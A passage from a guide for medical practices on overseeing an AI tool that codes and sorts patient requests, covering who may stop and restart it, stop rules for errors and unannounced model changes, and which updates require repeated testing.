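Before the silent trial begins, a practice should settle who can stop the tool. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had signed it, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state kept the pilot running but dropped two drugs from the list. For the acne pilot, Nolla met with the board before approval, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the company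 must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

For the practice's form, the rules might look like this:

| Signal | Action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's error leaves a red-flag symptom in the routine queue | Return to full review at once and reread the waiting requests | Any clinician on duty |
| The tool returns codes that aren't in the current release, or stops responding | Block its output; staff read requests in order of arrival | Any member of staff, or the software automatically |
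| The weekly audit finds six or more errors | Return the affected concepts to full review until someone finds the cause | Clinical safety officer |
| Reviewers catch too few planted errors | Shorten review sessions and add a second reader for red flags | Clinical safety officer |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Restore the old version or return to a silent trial | Clinical safety officer |

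One dangerous miss is enough to trigger the first rule, even if the tool's average accuracy is within its limits. Anyone on duty can stop the tool, but only the clinical safety officer should be able to restart it, and only after recording the cause and the evidence that the fix works. The supplier should have no veto. The practice also needs to rehearse working without the tool, because staff who have relied on it for a year to sort requests may be slow to sort them unaided.

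### Which changes require new tests

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption without the scrutiny it first received, TechTarget reports. US regulators can approve a plan for future changes in advance, so a manufacturer can update a tool within set limits without a full new approval. Shaw and colleagues note that questions remain about regulating updates, and that continuously learning devices are not used in UK healthcare.

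A practice's contract should require notice of every update and allow the practice to keep the old version while it tests the new one. Each mapping should include the version of the model that made it. The Patchs trial protocol identifies its model by a 32-character code, but practices in the trial get the latest version. If the model were updated partway through the year, the trial's result would combine two versions of the model unless the researchers separated them.

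The amount of testing should depend on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or method of finding candidates | Reference coding with fresh messages, reworded messages, then a silent trial |
| New terminology release | Automatic check of all codes, then the red-flag cases |
| New confidence threshold or red-flag rule | Stored test messages, then a larger audit for several weeks |
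| New language, age group or practice | Reference coding and user tests with those patients, then a silent trial |
| New form or review screen | User tests for the form; planted errors for the screen |
| Codes start to trigger a new action | New intended-use statement and risk assessment, then all four stages |

An urgent fix can't always wait for all of this. If the tool has begun to miss chest tightness, the practice should have clinicians go back to reading every message about chest symptoms, then install the fix and test it during that review.

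The practice needs two sets of test messages. Running a fixed set after every change can show whether an update has broken something that used to work. But the wording of this set will become dated, and the supplier will gradually learn what is in it, so the practice also needs fresh messages to test new claims about accuracy.
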